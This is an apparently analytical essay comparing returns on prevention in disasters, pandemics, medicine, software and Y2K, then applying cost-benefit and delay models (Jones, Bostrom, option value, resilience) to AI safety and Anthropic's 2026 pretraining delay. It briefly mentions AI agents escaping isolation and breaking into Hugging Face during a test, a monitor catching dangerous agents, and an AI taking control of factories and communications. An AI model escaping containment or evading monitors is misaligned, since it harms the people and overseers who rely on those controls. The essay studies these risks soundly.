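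A single ratio can also hide large uncertainty about costs. Making 2.5 million homes near wildland more fire-resistant would prevent $430 billion in losses, but the work could cost between $53 billion and $240 billion, so the ratio could be as high as 8 to 1 or as low as 2 to 1.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, estimated the return from spending and damage records for American counties. Their calculation runs as follows:

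1. When federal spending on preparedness over two presidential terms was 1% higher, disaster damage in the next term was 0.105% lower.
2. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so the reduction was worth about $49 million.
3. One percent of the preparedness spending was $6.7 million, so each dollar avoided about $7.37 of damage within one term.
4. Adding later terms, with 4% interest and 6% wear a year, brings the total to about $15.

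Healy and Malhotra's $15 estimate has a wide margin of error, with a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27 implied by their standard error. The method accounts for permanent differences between counties, but a county that received more money might also have changed in other ways. They also point out that $15 is an average. If the government funds the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will achieve less.

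They then looked at presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there. They separately estimated that a 1% rise in relief nationwide, about $122 million over a four-year term, would win some 4,500 votes, or one for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Each year over this period, the federal government spent about $3 billion on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

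This gives politicians little electoral reason to spend on prevention. Healy and Malhotra estimate that spending another dollar per American on preparedness would have cost $291 million and produced a net benefit of about $4 billion, but won no votes. Impatience alone doesn't seem to explain this, since voters ignored even preparedness projects that began and ended within one president's term. They also ignored relief that went to shared needs such as clearing debris, and rewarded only direct payments to individuals. Just 0.4% of preparedness money took that form, so the data can't show whether voters would reward preparedness money paid directly to them.

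Later work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, from 2022, reached a different conclusion about voters. They found that legislators underestimate public interest in preparedness, according to a summary in 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. If they are right, some of the shortage of preparedness comes from politicians misjudging the public. The two findings could both be true, though, because people can care about flood defences without changing their vote over them.

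Voters can also encourage too much prevention. Healy and Malhotra suggest that airport security after the September 2001 attacks may be an example, since passengers see it every time they fly. Public concern about a risk can fade quickly. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern.

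### Pandemics

In 2020, Dobson and colleagues estimated the cost of stopping animal viruses from reaching people, by testing livestock, slowing deforestation and controlling the trade in wildlife and wild meat. According to *Infection threat shapes our social instincts*, a review that cites their work, these measures might cost up to $31 billion a year, while Covid-19 would cost $11.5 trillion in lost productivity. The measures would break even if they cut the chance of another such pandemic in the next year by about a quarter.

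To break even, the measures must cut the annual probability of such a pandemic by 0.27 percentage points ($31 billion divided by $11.5 trillion). That is about a quarter of the risk only if such pandemics come roughly once a century. If they come every 30 years, preventing one in 12 would be enough, but if they come every 300 years, the measures would have to prevent four out of five.

Other estimates have the same structure. *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* cites figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization of $10.3–11.5 billion a year for prevention and $30.1 billion for managing pandemics. *Rethinking the COVID-19 Pandemic* compares $4.5 billion of investment in public health with yearly pandemic losses of $60 billion, or as much as $490 billion with indirect costs. Treating each cost as a yearly bill gives the share of the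 loss that prevention would have to remove:

| Estimate | Cost a year | Loss a year | Share that prevention must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobson and colleagues, one pandemic a century | $31 billion | $115 billion | 27% |
| Food and Agriculture Organization | $10.3–11.5 billion | $30.1 billion | 34–38% |
| Public health investment, direct losses | $4.5 billion | $60 billion | 7.5% |
| Public health investment, all losses | $4.5 billion | $490 billion | 0.9% |

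The review describes the second row as a 3 to 1 cost advantage for prevention, but this ratio only compares two costs. The break-even shares in the last column are more useful, and most look achievable. However, they only show how effective the measures must be to break even, and there is much less evidence on how effective they would be.

Estimates of the losses are also rough. *One Health, emerging infectious diseases and wildlife* reports a calculation by Pike and colleagues that reducing deforestation and other causes of new diseases would return ten times its cost. It also reports that estimates of the cost of the 2003 SARS outbreak run from $5 billion to $50 billion. That is a tenfold range, so uncertainty about the loss alone could be as large as the claimed return.

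Pandemic funding, like disaster spending, seems to favor response over prevention. *Prevention of zoonotic spillover* argues that the World Bank's Pandemic Fund appears to focus on detecting and responding to human illness and to give too little priority to keeping viruses from jumping to people.

### Medicine

Medicine has a very large literature on the value of prevention, and its results are less favorable. Cohen, Neumann and Weinstein reviewed it in 2008, when American presidential candidates were promising large savings from preventive care. In a passage quoted by Healthcare Economist (2009), they wrote that some measures save money, but "the vast majority reviewed in the health economics literature do not."

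*An Ounce of Prevention* (Newhouse, 2020) groups preventive health measures by their cost per quality-adjusted life year gained, a unit that counts a year of perfect health as 1 and a year of illness as less than 1. About 20% of the measures improve health and save money, as most vaccines do. Another 60% or so cost less than $100,000 per quality-adjusted year, a common American limit for good value. About 10% cost between $100,000 and $1 million, and the last 10% either cost more than that or make people less healthy.

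When preventive care fails to save money, the main reason is that doctors have to treat or test many people to prevent one case. Cohen and colleagues, quoted in CBS News' *CBO Brings Obama Back To Earth on Preventive Care*, write that screening costs more than it saves when very few of the people screened would have become ill. Suppose 1,000 people each take a $200 course of pills. Without the pills, ten would have a heart attack that costs $30,000 to treat, and the pills prevent three of these. The pills cost $200,000 and save $90,000, a net cost of $110,000. But if each person spared a heart attack gains five healthy years, the pills cost about $7,300 per healthy year gained, which is excellent value.

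Newhouse thinks it is misguided to ask whether prevention saves money, since nobody asks whether cancer treatment does. Prevention is like insurance in that the cost is immediate and certain, but the benefit may never come. The Skeptical OB's *An ounce of prevention is worth … only an ounce of cure* quotes Cohen and colleagues' finding, from 599 studies, that prevention and treatment have very similar ranges of value for money.

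Screening also produces false alarms. In a large study that Newhouse describes, mammography flagged 116 of every 1,000 women, and 111 of those flagged did not have breast cancer. The scans found about five cancers and missed one. The follow-up tests cost money and can cause complications. Over ten years, about 61% of women screened annually would have at least one false alarm, compared with 42% of those screened every two years.

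Preventive rules may save money more often than preventive services. *A Scoping Review on the Economic Impacts of Healthy Ageing Promotion* found that preventive regulation saved money in all 12 studies that examined it, while most programmes delivered to individuals were worth their cost but did not save money. A rule can reach everyone without individual appointments. But a study that counts only health budgets would miss what the rule costs businesses and their customers.

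### Software defects

Programmers have a saying that a mistake costs far more to fix the later someone finds it. Barry Boehm and Victor Basili put this first in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), writing that fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times" as expensive as fixing it during early design, though closer to five times for small, noncritical systems. McConnell (2001), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, cites an earlier estimate of 50 to 200 times.

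The evidence for these numbers is weak. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every citation back to a 1981 book by Boehm and related work. The book drew on large projects from the 1970s, and the underlying data are not available. Another popular set of ratios, which puts the cost of a fix after release at 60 to 100 times that of an early fix, is attributed to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". Laurent Bossavit found in *Rubric* that the institute was a training programme and that the original citation was to course notes. *Diseased disciplines* describes a chart that later writers replaced with a different one while still citing the original author. That author had admitted in an earlier article that the study hadn't accurately recorded repair times.

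Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. They divided the time developers spent on each review or test by the number of defects it found, and compared early checks with later ones.

| When the defect arose | Median minutes at the first check | Highest median at a later check | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |
| Planning | 8 | 24 | 3 times |
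| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 2.5 times |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 1.5 times |
| Coding | 10 | 16 | 1.6 times |

Only the increase for planning defects was statistically significant. Slow fixes did not take vastly longer either. At the 90th percentile, the time to fix a requirements defect rose from 42 minutes to at most 126.

The main weakness is that the data stop before delivery, while the largest increase is claimed to come after delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older charts showed increases of 40 to 100 times even before delivery, and that their own data show nothing close to that. All the projects also used the same disciplined management method, developed by the employer of two of the study's four authors, and most were small, with a median length of about two months. The newsletter *Computer Things* (2021) still leans towards the view that late discovery costs more for some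 defects, because the slowest defects to fix tend to be design flaws.

The study is good evidence against a universal 100-fold rule for programmers' time, but it doesn't measure the harm a defect does to customers. In the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, most of the damage came from crashed computers, and the time spent correcting the faulty update was a trivial part of the total cost.

### The year-2000 repairs

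Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent years correcting them, and estimates of the worldwide cost usually range from $300 billion to $600 billion. Few serious failures occurred when the date came. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had never been real.

The quiet New Year was only weak evidence about whether the danger had been real. Suppose someone had thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance the danger was real, and a 90% chance that repairs would prevent serious trouble if it was. A quiet New Year would lower the first figure only to 47%.

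Countries such as Italy and Russia did less to prepare for the year 2000 and also escaped serious trouble, which gave sceptics a better argument. But those countries may have relied less on old software, and they could use corrected programs that others had paid for. The most direct evidence came from tests before 2000, in which programmers set the clocks on test machines forward and watched what failed. A program that crashed in these tests clearly needed attention, though the tests couldn't show whether fixing it early was cheaper than fixing it after a crash.

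AI companies can collect evidence of the same kind. If a test before release shows that a model will break out of its isolated environment, the company has a reason to improve the isolation, whatever happens later. A year without a disaster would be much weaker evidence that the improvement was needed.

### How much carries over to AI

None of these ratios can be used as an estimate of the return on AI safety. Flood engineers have records of how often rivers rise, and after a storm they can compare houses on the same street. The National Institute of Building Sciences describes a raised house in Gilchrist, Texas, that survived Hurricane Ike in 2008 while neighbours whose houses didn't meet the building code lost everything. Nobody knows how often AI catastrophes would occur, and nobody has tested a remedy against one. For smaller failures, such as intrusions and data leaks, companies could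 build a record by comparing incidents with and without a given safeguard.

Published successes may also be a biased sample. The institute reports that the brewer Anheuser-Busch spent $11 million strengthening a Californian brewery just before the 1994 Northridge earthquake and saved $2 billion, a return of about 180 to 1. We hear about the brewery because the earthquake came. If 100 companies each spent $11 million and only one of them had an earthquake, the return for the group would be 1.8 to 1. Medicine has the most mixed results, probably because reviewers there have counted the failures as well as the successes. I would expect similarly mixed results if anyone examined several hundred AI safeguards.

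The arithmetic of screening carries over to AI better than the ratios do, because it depends on how rare the problem is, whatever the problem. Suppose a company runs a million AI agents and ten do something dangerous. A monitor that catches all ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces about 10,000 false alarms. At $20 per review, the company pays about $200,000, or $20,000 per dangerous agent caught. That is cheap if a typical case would lead to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but wasteful if most would do a few hundred dollars of damage.

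The same politics probably apply to AI. Testing a model before release protects everyone a little but pays no one directly, so it resembles the spending that voters ignored. A serious incident could raise interest for a while, but the experience of New Orleans suggests that the interest may not last two years. Safety work that needs new public money every year is therefore more vulnerable to a loss of interest than a rule that stays in force until someone repeals it. Building codes have lasted as rules of this kind, and they also have the highest ratio in the institute's table.

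## What prevention costs, and when waiting is better

The cost of building codes is easy to see because builders pay it. Much of the harm from slowing down AI would fall on people who never learn that the delay hurt them, such as a patient whose cure arrives a year too late. A fair case for prevention has to include these losses and the chance that a precaution makes matters worse.

### Four kinds of cost

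Direct spending is the easiest cost to count. It covers staff, computing power and testing, and somebody has to approve the budget.

Lost benefits can be far larger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for slower development but also describes what could be lost by it. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 170,000 people die worldwide each day. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a share invented here for illustration, each day of delay would mean about 17,000 deaths that it could have prevented.

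False alarms waste time and damage credibility. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists more than a dozen ways a pause in AI development could backfire. If the pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one when it would help. Chips and algorithms may also keep improving during the pause, so that progress afterwards comes in a sudden and more dangerous jump.

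Finally, a precaution can move risk elsewhere. Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to be first to build a dangerous kind of AI. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if the careful company is first and 6% if the careless one is, so the overall risk is 4%. The careful company then takes extra time, which cuts its own risk to 1% but lowers its chance of being first to 30%. The overall risk becomes

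(0.3 × 1%) + (0.7 × 6%) = 4.5%

and the precaution has made the world less safe. It helps only if the careful company keeps more than a 40% chance of being first. If both companies took the time and halved their risks, the total would fall to 2%.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which everyone would gain from slowing down together but each company loses by doing it alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic said a pause would need all the leading companies to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed. One of those critics,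 the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, doubts that Anthropic really wants to slow down.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In his 2025 model, Charles Jones asked how much to spend on safety to lower the risk. He had earlier studied how much risk to accept for a higher income in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), which leaves out safety spending. The figures below come from the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023).

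Suppose that AI raises everyone's consumption by a share g for each year it runs, and that each year carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, another year costs 6% of consumption and gains 10%, so people should run the AI. If δ is 2%, the cost is 12% and they should never switch it on.

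The value of life rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar matters less to them. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, they should stop once v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. Halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar twice as valuable to them if γ is 1, four times as valuable if it is 2, and eight times if it is 3.

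| γ | Rise in consumption before stopping | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

The gap between the rows is so large because satisfaction has an upper limit when γ is above 1 but not when γ is 1. When γ is 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum, so even infinite wealth could add only the remaining seventh. Few well-off people would risk their lives for that. Jones points out that poor people have more reason to accept the gamble, and someone living on a tenth of the American average might take it.

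In Jones's fuller model, the only choice is between using AI permanently and never using it. Using it carries a one-off risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
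| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than wealth does, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and the death rate adds another 1%, for a total of 2%. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5%, which makes the stream of future life worth a third more. A 25% risk of losing all of it would cancel that gain, and this 25% makes up most of the acceptable risk in the last column.

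So the acceptable risk depends on a medical forecast at least as much as on an economic one. Someone who expects AI mainly to raise incomes should refuse a 10% risk of extinction if γ is 2 or more, while someone who expects it to double the human lifespan might accept that risk. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that extinction is much worse than the number of deaths alone would suggest should want lower limits than those in the table.

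Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until safety work has lowered the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds that option to the model. With 30% growth under AI, a six-month pause that lowered the yearly risk from 1% to 0.9% or 0.95% could raise the value of the future by up to 3.3%. In most of the cases considered, however, the pause lowered that value by up to about 0.4%. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in a separate calculation of the best pause length. The corrected code gives pausing as the better choice in some cases where the original did not.

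### Bostrom on delay

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom argued that if future people count as much as present ones and humanity could settle the surrounding galaxies, each second of delay would lose the chance of about 100 trillion lives, even on a conservative estimate. He concluded that a utilitarian should still care far more about safety than about speed, because the galaxies will last for billions of years and any realistic delay is tiny by comparison. If the future lasts a billion years, lowering the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years.

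Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people who are already alive, and it reaches a very different result. It compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is less than

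1 − (40 ÷ 1,400) = 97%

If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The more useful part of the paper asks how long to wait when safety work keeps lowering the risk. In the basic model, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (k + m₀)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and k is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1 in 40 and m₁ at 1 in 1,400. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, k is about 0.105 and the launch point is a risk of 19%. At that level another year of work would remove just under two percentage points of risk. Meanwhile 2.5% of people would die, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch.

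| Share of the risk removed each year | Best wait if the risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is short when safety work is fast, because the work is soon done. It is often short when safety work is very slow too, because waiting achieves little. Discounting future years by 3% makes some waits much longer. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, it changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

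The model's death rate is too high, however. It assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, or about 205 million people. The paper's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the population. The model correctly assumes that people have about 40 years left on average, but it spreads their deaths evenly, when most are decades away. This overstates the harm of a short delay roughly threefold. With the real death rate and 10% safety progress, the launch point falls from a risk of 19% to about 6%, and the best wait for a starting risk of 20% rises from eight months to around ten years.

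Later versions of the model distinguish delay before a dangerous system exists from delay afterwards. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can examine it, so he recommends building it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years. This advice is sensible only if the company can keep the system from escaping and rivals from stealing it.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future people. He also argues that most people alive today would be appalled by a 95%, or even a 1%, chance of being killed by AI in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes such a gamble. Bostrom says that his own paper covers only one moral perspective and doesn't support any particular policy, but Häggström regards this disclaimer as a way of avoiding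 responsibility for the conclusion.

The objection about future people is the strongest, and Bostrom's own 2003 arithmetic supports it. Even modest concern for later generations would lengthen the waits considerably. But the paper shows that doing nothing is dangerous too, and someone who is 80 and ill could reasonably object to a delay that a healthy 20-year-old would hardly notice.

### The value of waiting

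The delays Bostrom describes are worthwhile because safety work lowers the risk. Waiting can also be worthwhile when the risk stays the same, if people learn more about it in the meantime. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed this in 1974 for irreversible decisions, such as building a dam that floods a valley.

Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights now or in a year. Publishing now brings $20 million of benefits in the first year. After that, there is an 80% chance that the model proves harmless and brings another $100 million, and a 20% chance that it proves dangerous and does $400 million of damage. Researchers will know whether the model is dangerous by the end of the first year.

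| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 + (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 400) = $20 million |
| Wait a year, then publish only if harmless | 0.8 × 100 = $80 million |
| Publish now, if it were possible to recall the weights | 20 + (0.8 × 100) = $100 million |

Waiting is worth four times as much as publishing now, so publishing now is a mistake even though its $20 million value passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Waiting loses this advantage if the developer can undo the decision to publish, or if the researchers learn nothing during the year, in which case the developer gives up $20 million for no benefit.

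The same reasoning can count against prevention. Suppose a $60 million safeguard would completely remove a danger, but the developer can't get the money back if the safeguard turns out to be unnecessary. The danger has a 20% chance of being real, and if it is, it will do $400 million of damage. Building the safeguard now is worth (0.2 × 400) − 60 = $20 million. Waiting a year and building it only if the danger is real is worth 0.2 × (400 − 60) = $68 million.

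This assumes that the damage can't happen during the year of waiting. If it can, building now is better when a real danger has more than a 71% chance of striking within that year. For damage of $4 billion, the threshold drops to 6%. Waiting for better evidence is therefore a good policy for moderate harms but a poor one for catastrophes, unless people can be confident of a warning.

Delay can also raise the price of the safeguard. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people could easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and households depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. If the $60 million safeguard would cost $300 million a year later, waiting would be worth only 0.2 × (400 − 300) = $20 million, the same as acting now.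 Collingridge recommended favoring technologies and decisions that people can correct cheaply after a mistake. In the example, that means paying something to keep the later price down.

### Learning by waiting and learning by testing

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied the case for waiting to AI. In their model, a new technology raises productivity but might cause a disaster, and society learns over time whether it will. Some of the damage is irreversible because not every industry that has adopted the technology can stop using it. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first, then faster as disaster comes to seem less likely. Surprisingly, if the damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because the potential damage grows larger before anyone knows whether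 the technology is safe.

The weak point is that time alone teaches people little about a technology that nobody is using. Joshua Gans argued in 2024 that people discover AI's social costs by using it, which could justify faster adoption so long as they can reverse it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, take a position between the two. In their model a developer can try a system on a limited number of users, and the probability of learning how harmful it is depends on that number:

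probability of learning = (users ÷ κ)^α

where κ is the number of users that guarantees an answer and α sets how quickly a larger test improves the odds. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, a test on 2,500 people has a 50% chance of giving an answer.

They recommend that a regulator either approve a system at once or require a test of a given size, then use the result to decide between full release and withdrawal. Taxes on harm work less well in the model because developers expect less damage from their products than the public does, and the regulator can't observe how much less. Britain's financial regulator has let firms test new products on small groups of customers since 2015, and more than 50 other regulators have copied the idea.

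For most AI products, testing seems clearly better than waiting because it produces information sooner and some people get the benefits during the test. But in the model, a small test does only a little harm and the developer can withdraw the system afterwards. Neither assumption is safe for the most capable agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. For systems like those, Acemoglu and Lensman's slower approach is the better guide until developers can contain the agents during a test.

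### The case for resilience

All these models assume that people can name the danger they are waiting to learn about. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that they often can't. He thought societies had become safer largely by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them, and that a rule allowing no trial without proof of safety would also prevent the discoveries that make people safer. His favourite example was jogging, which raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it over a lifetime. He accepted that anticipating a danger works well when experts understand it, but otherwise thought it better to build up general resources, such as wealth and knowledge, that help with whatever happens.

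Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are critics of catastrophe forecasts, made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They prefer building resilience to restricting access to powerful models, because restrictions are hard to enforce and leave the world dependent on a few companies whose failure would affect everyone. The economic effects have been slow to appear so far, as they predicted. But the break-in at Hugging Face is awkward for their view, because a single company's experiment caused it without wide adoption.

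Jackson argues that accidents with AI will become a normal part of life, whatever anyone does to prevent them. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that nobody can foresee some combinations of small failures in complex, tightly connected systems. Jackson recommends limits on how fast an AI agent can act, ways to shut off one customer's system without closing a whole data centre, and backup methods that work without AI. The backups also partly answer Collingridge's dilemma, since a hospital that can still run on paper can keep working after it switches off a faulty system.

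Jackson claims that resilience could decide who gains most from AI. If AI brings a country $100 billion of benefits and $98 billion of damage a year, its net gain is $2 billion a year. A rival that adopts AI five years later but suffers 5% less damage gains $6.9 billion a year, and its total gain overtakes the leader's about two years after it adopts AI. This result depends heavily on the damage being almost as large as the benefits. If the damage were only $20 billion a year, the rival would need about 400 years to catch up.

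The case for resilience is weakest when recovery is impossible, because people have to survive a failure to learn from it. Suppose the United States has a 30% chance each year of a recoverable failure that costs $10 billion. Halving the cost of each failure would save $1.5 billion a year on average. Halving the chance of extinction would be worth more than that if the chance is above about one in a million a year, even counting only the $3.3 quadrillion loss to Americans. This comparison assumes that people know how to do both, but they know far more about repairing crashed computers than about preventing extinction.

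Some resilience measures help against the worst outcomes. Stocks of protective equipment and the ability to make vaccines quickly could stop an engineered pandemic before it killed everyone. They would do much less against an AI system that had taken control of the factories and communications needed for a response. Jackson sets extinction aside and says that the paper is not an argument against prevention. That seems right, because resilience deserves most of the money where societies can expect to recover, but they have to rely almost entirely on prevention where they can't.

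### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights. He said that no incident prompted the decision, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). If each employee costs $1 million a year, an invented figure, that is at least $100 million a year in direct spending.

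In a model by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is plausible, since other companies kept training and Anthropic's researchers could keep working with the models they had. The group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is far shorter than that, so the group thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

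Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers would lose little while they wait, because the previous model is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

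Amodei can take the delay as proof that a company in a close race can still put safety first. Critics who want a longer pause take the two to three days as proof that voluntary action by one company achieves almost nothing. People who oppose pauses could cite the same figure to argue that Anthropic gave up part of its lead for no benefit.

The figure of two and a half days is a poor measure of whether the delay was worthwhile, because Anthropic's stated aim was better security and alignment, which depend on what its staff do with the six weeks. The figure also means that the public lost very little. If useful abilities arrive two and a half days later, and AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, the delay results in about 42,500 more deaths. Lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in 190,000 would make up for that. It is unknown whether six weeks of work can do so, but a delay of several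 years would need a far larger reduction.

The timing is also better than Bostrom's model implies. Researchers can't study an AI system that doesn't exist yet, so a pause before training helps alignment less than a pause afterwards. But a company needs security in place before there is anything to steal.

In September, after earlier temporary slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and should use the extra time to put serious preventative controls in place. In January, outside auditors could check whether Anthropic has done this by testing whether its model weights are harder to steal than in November.
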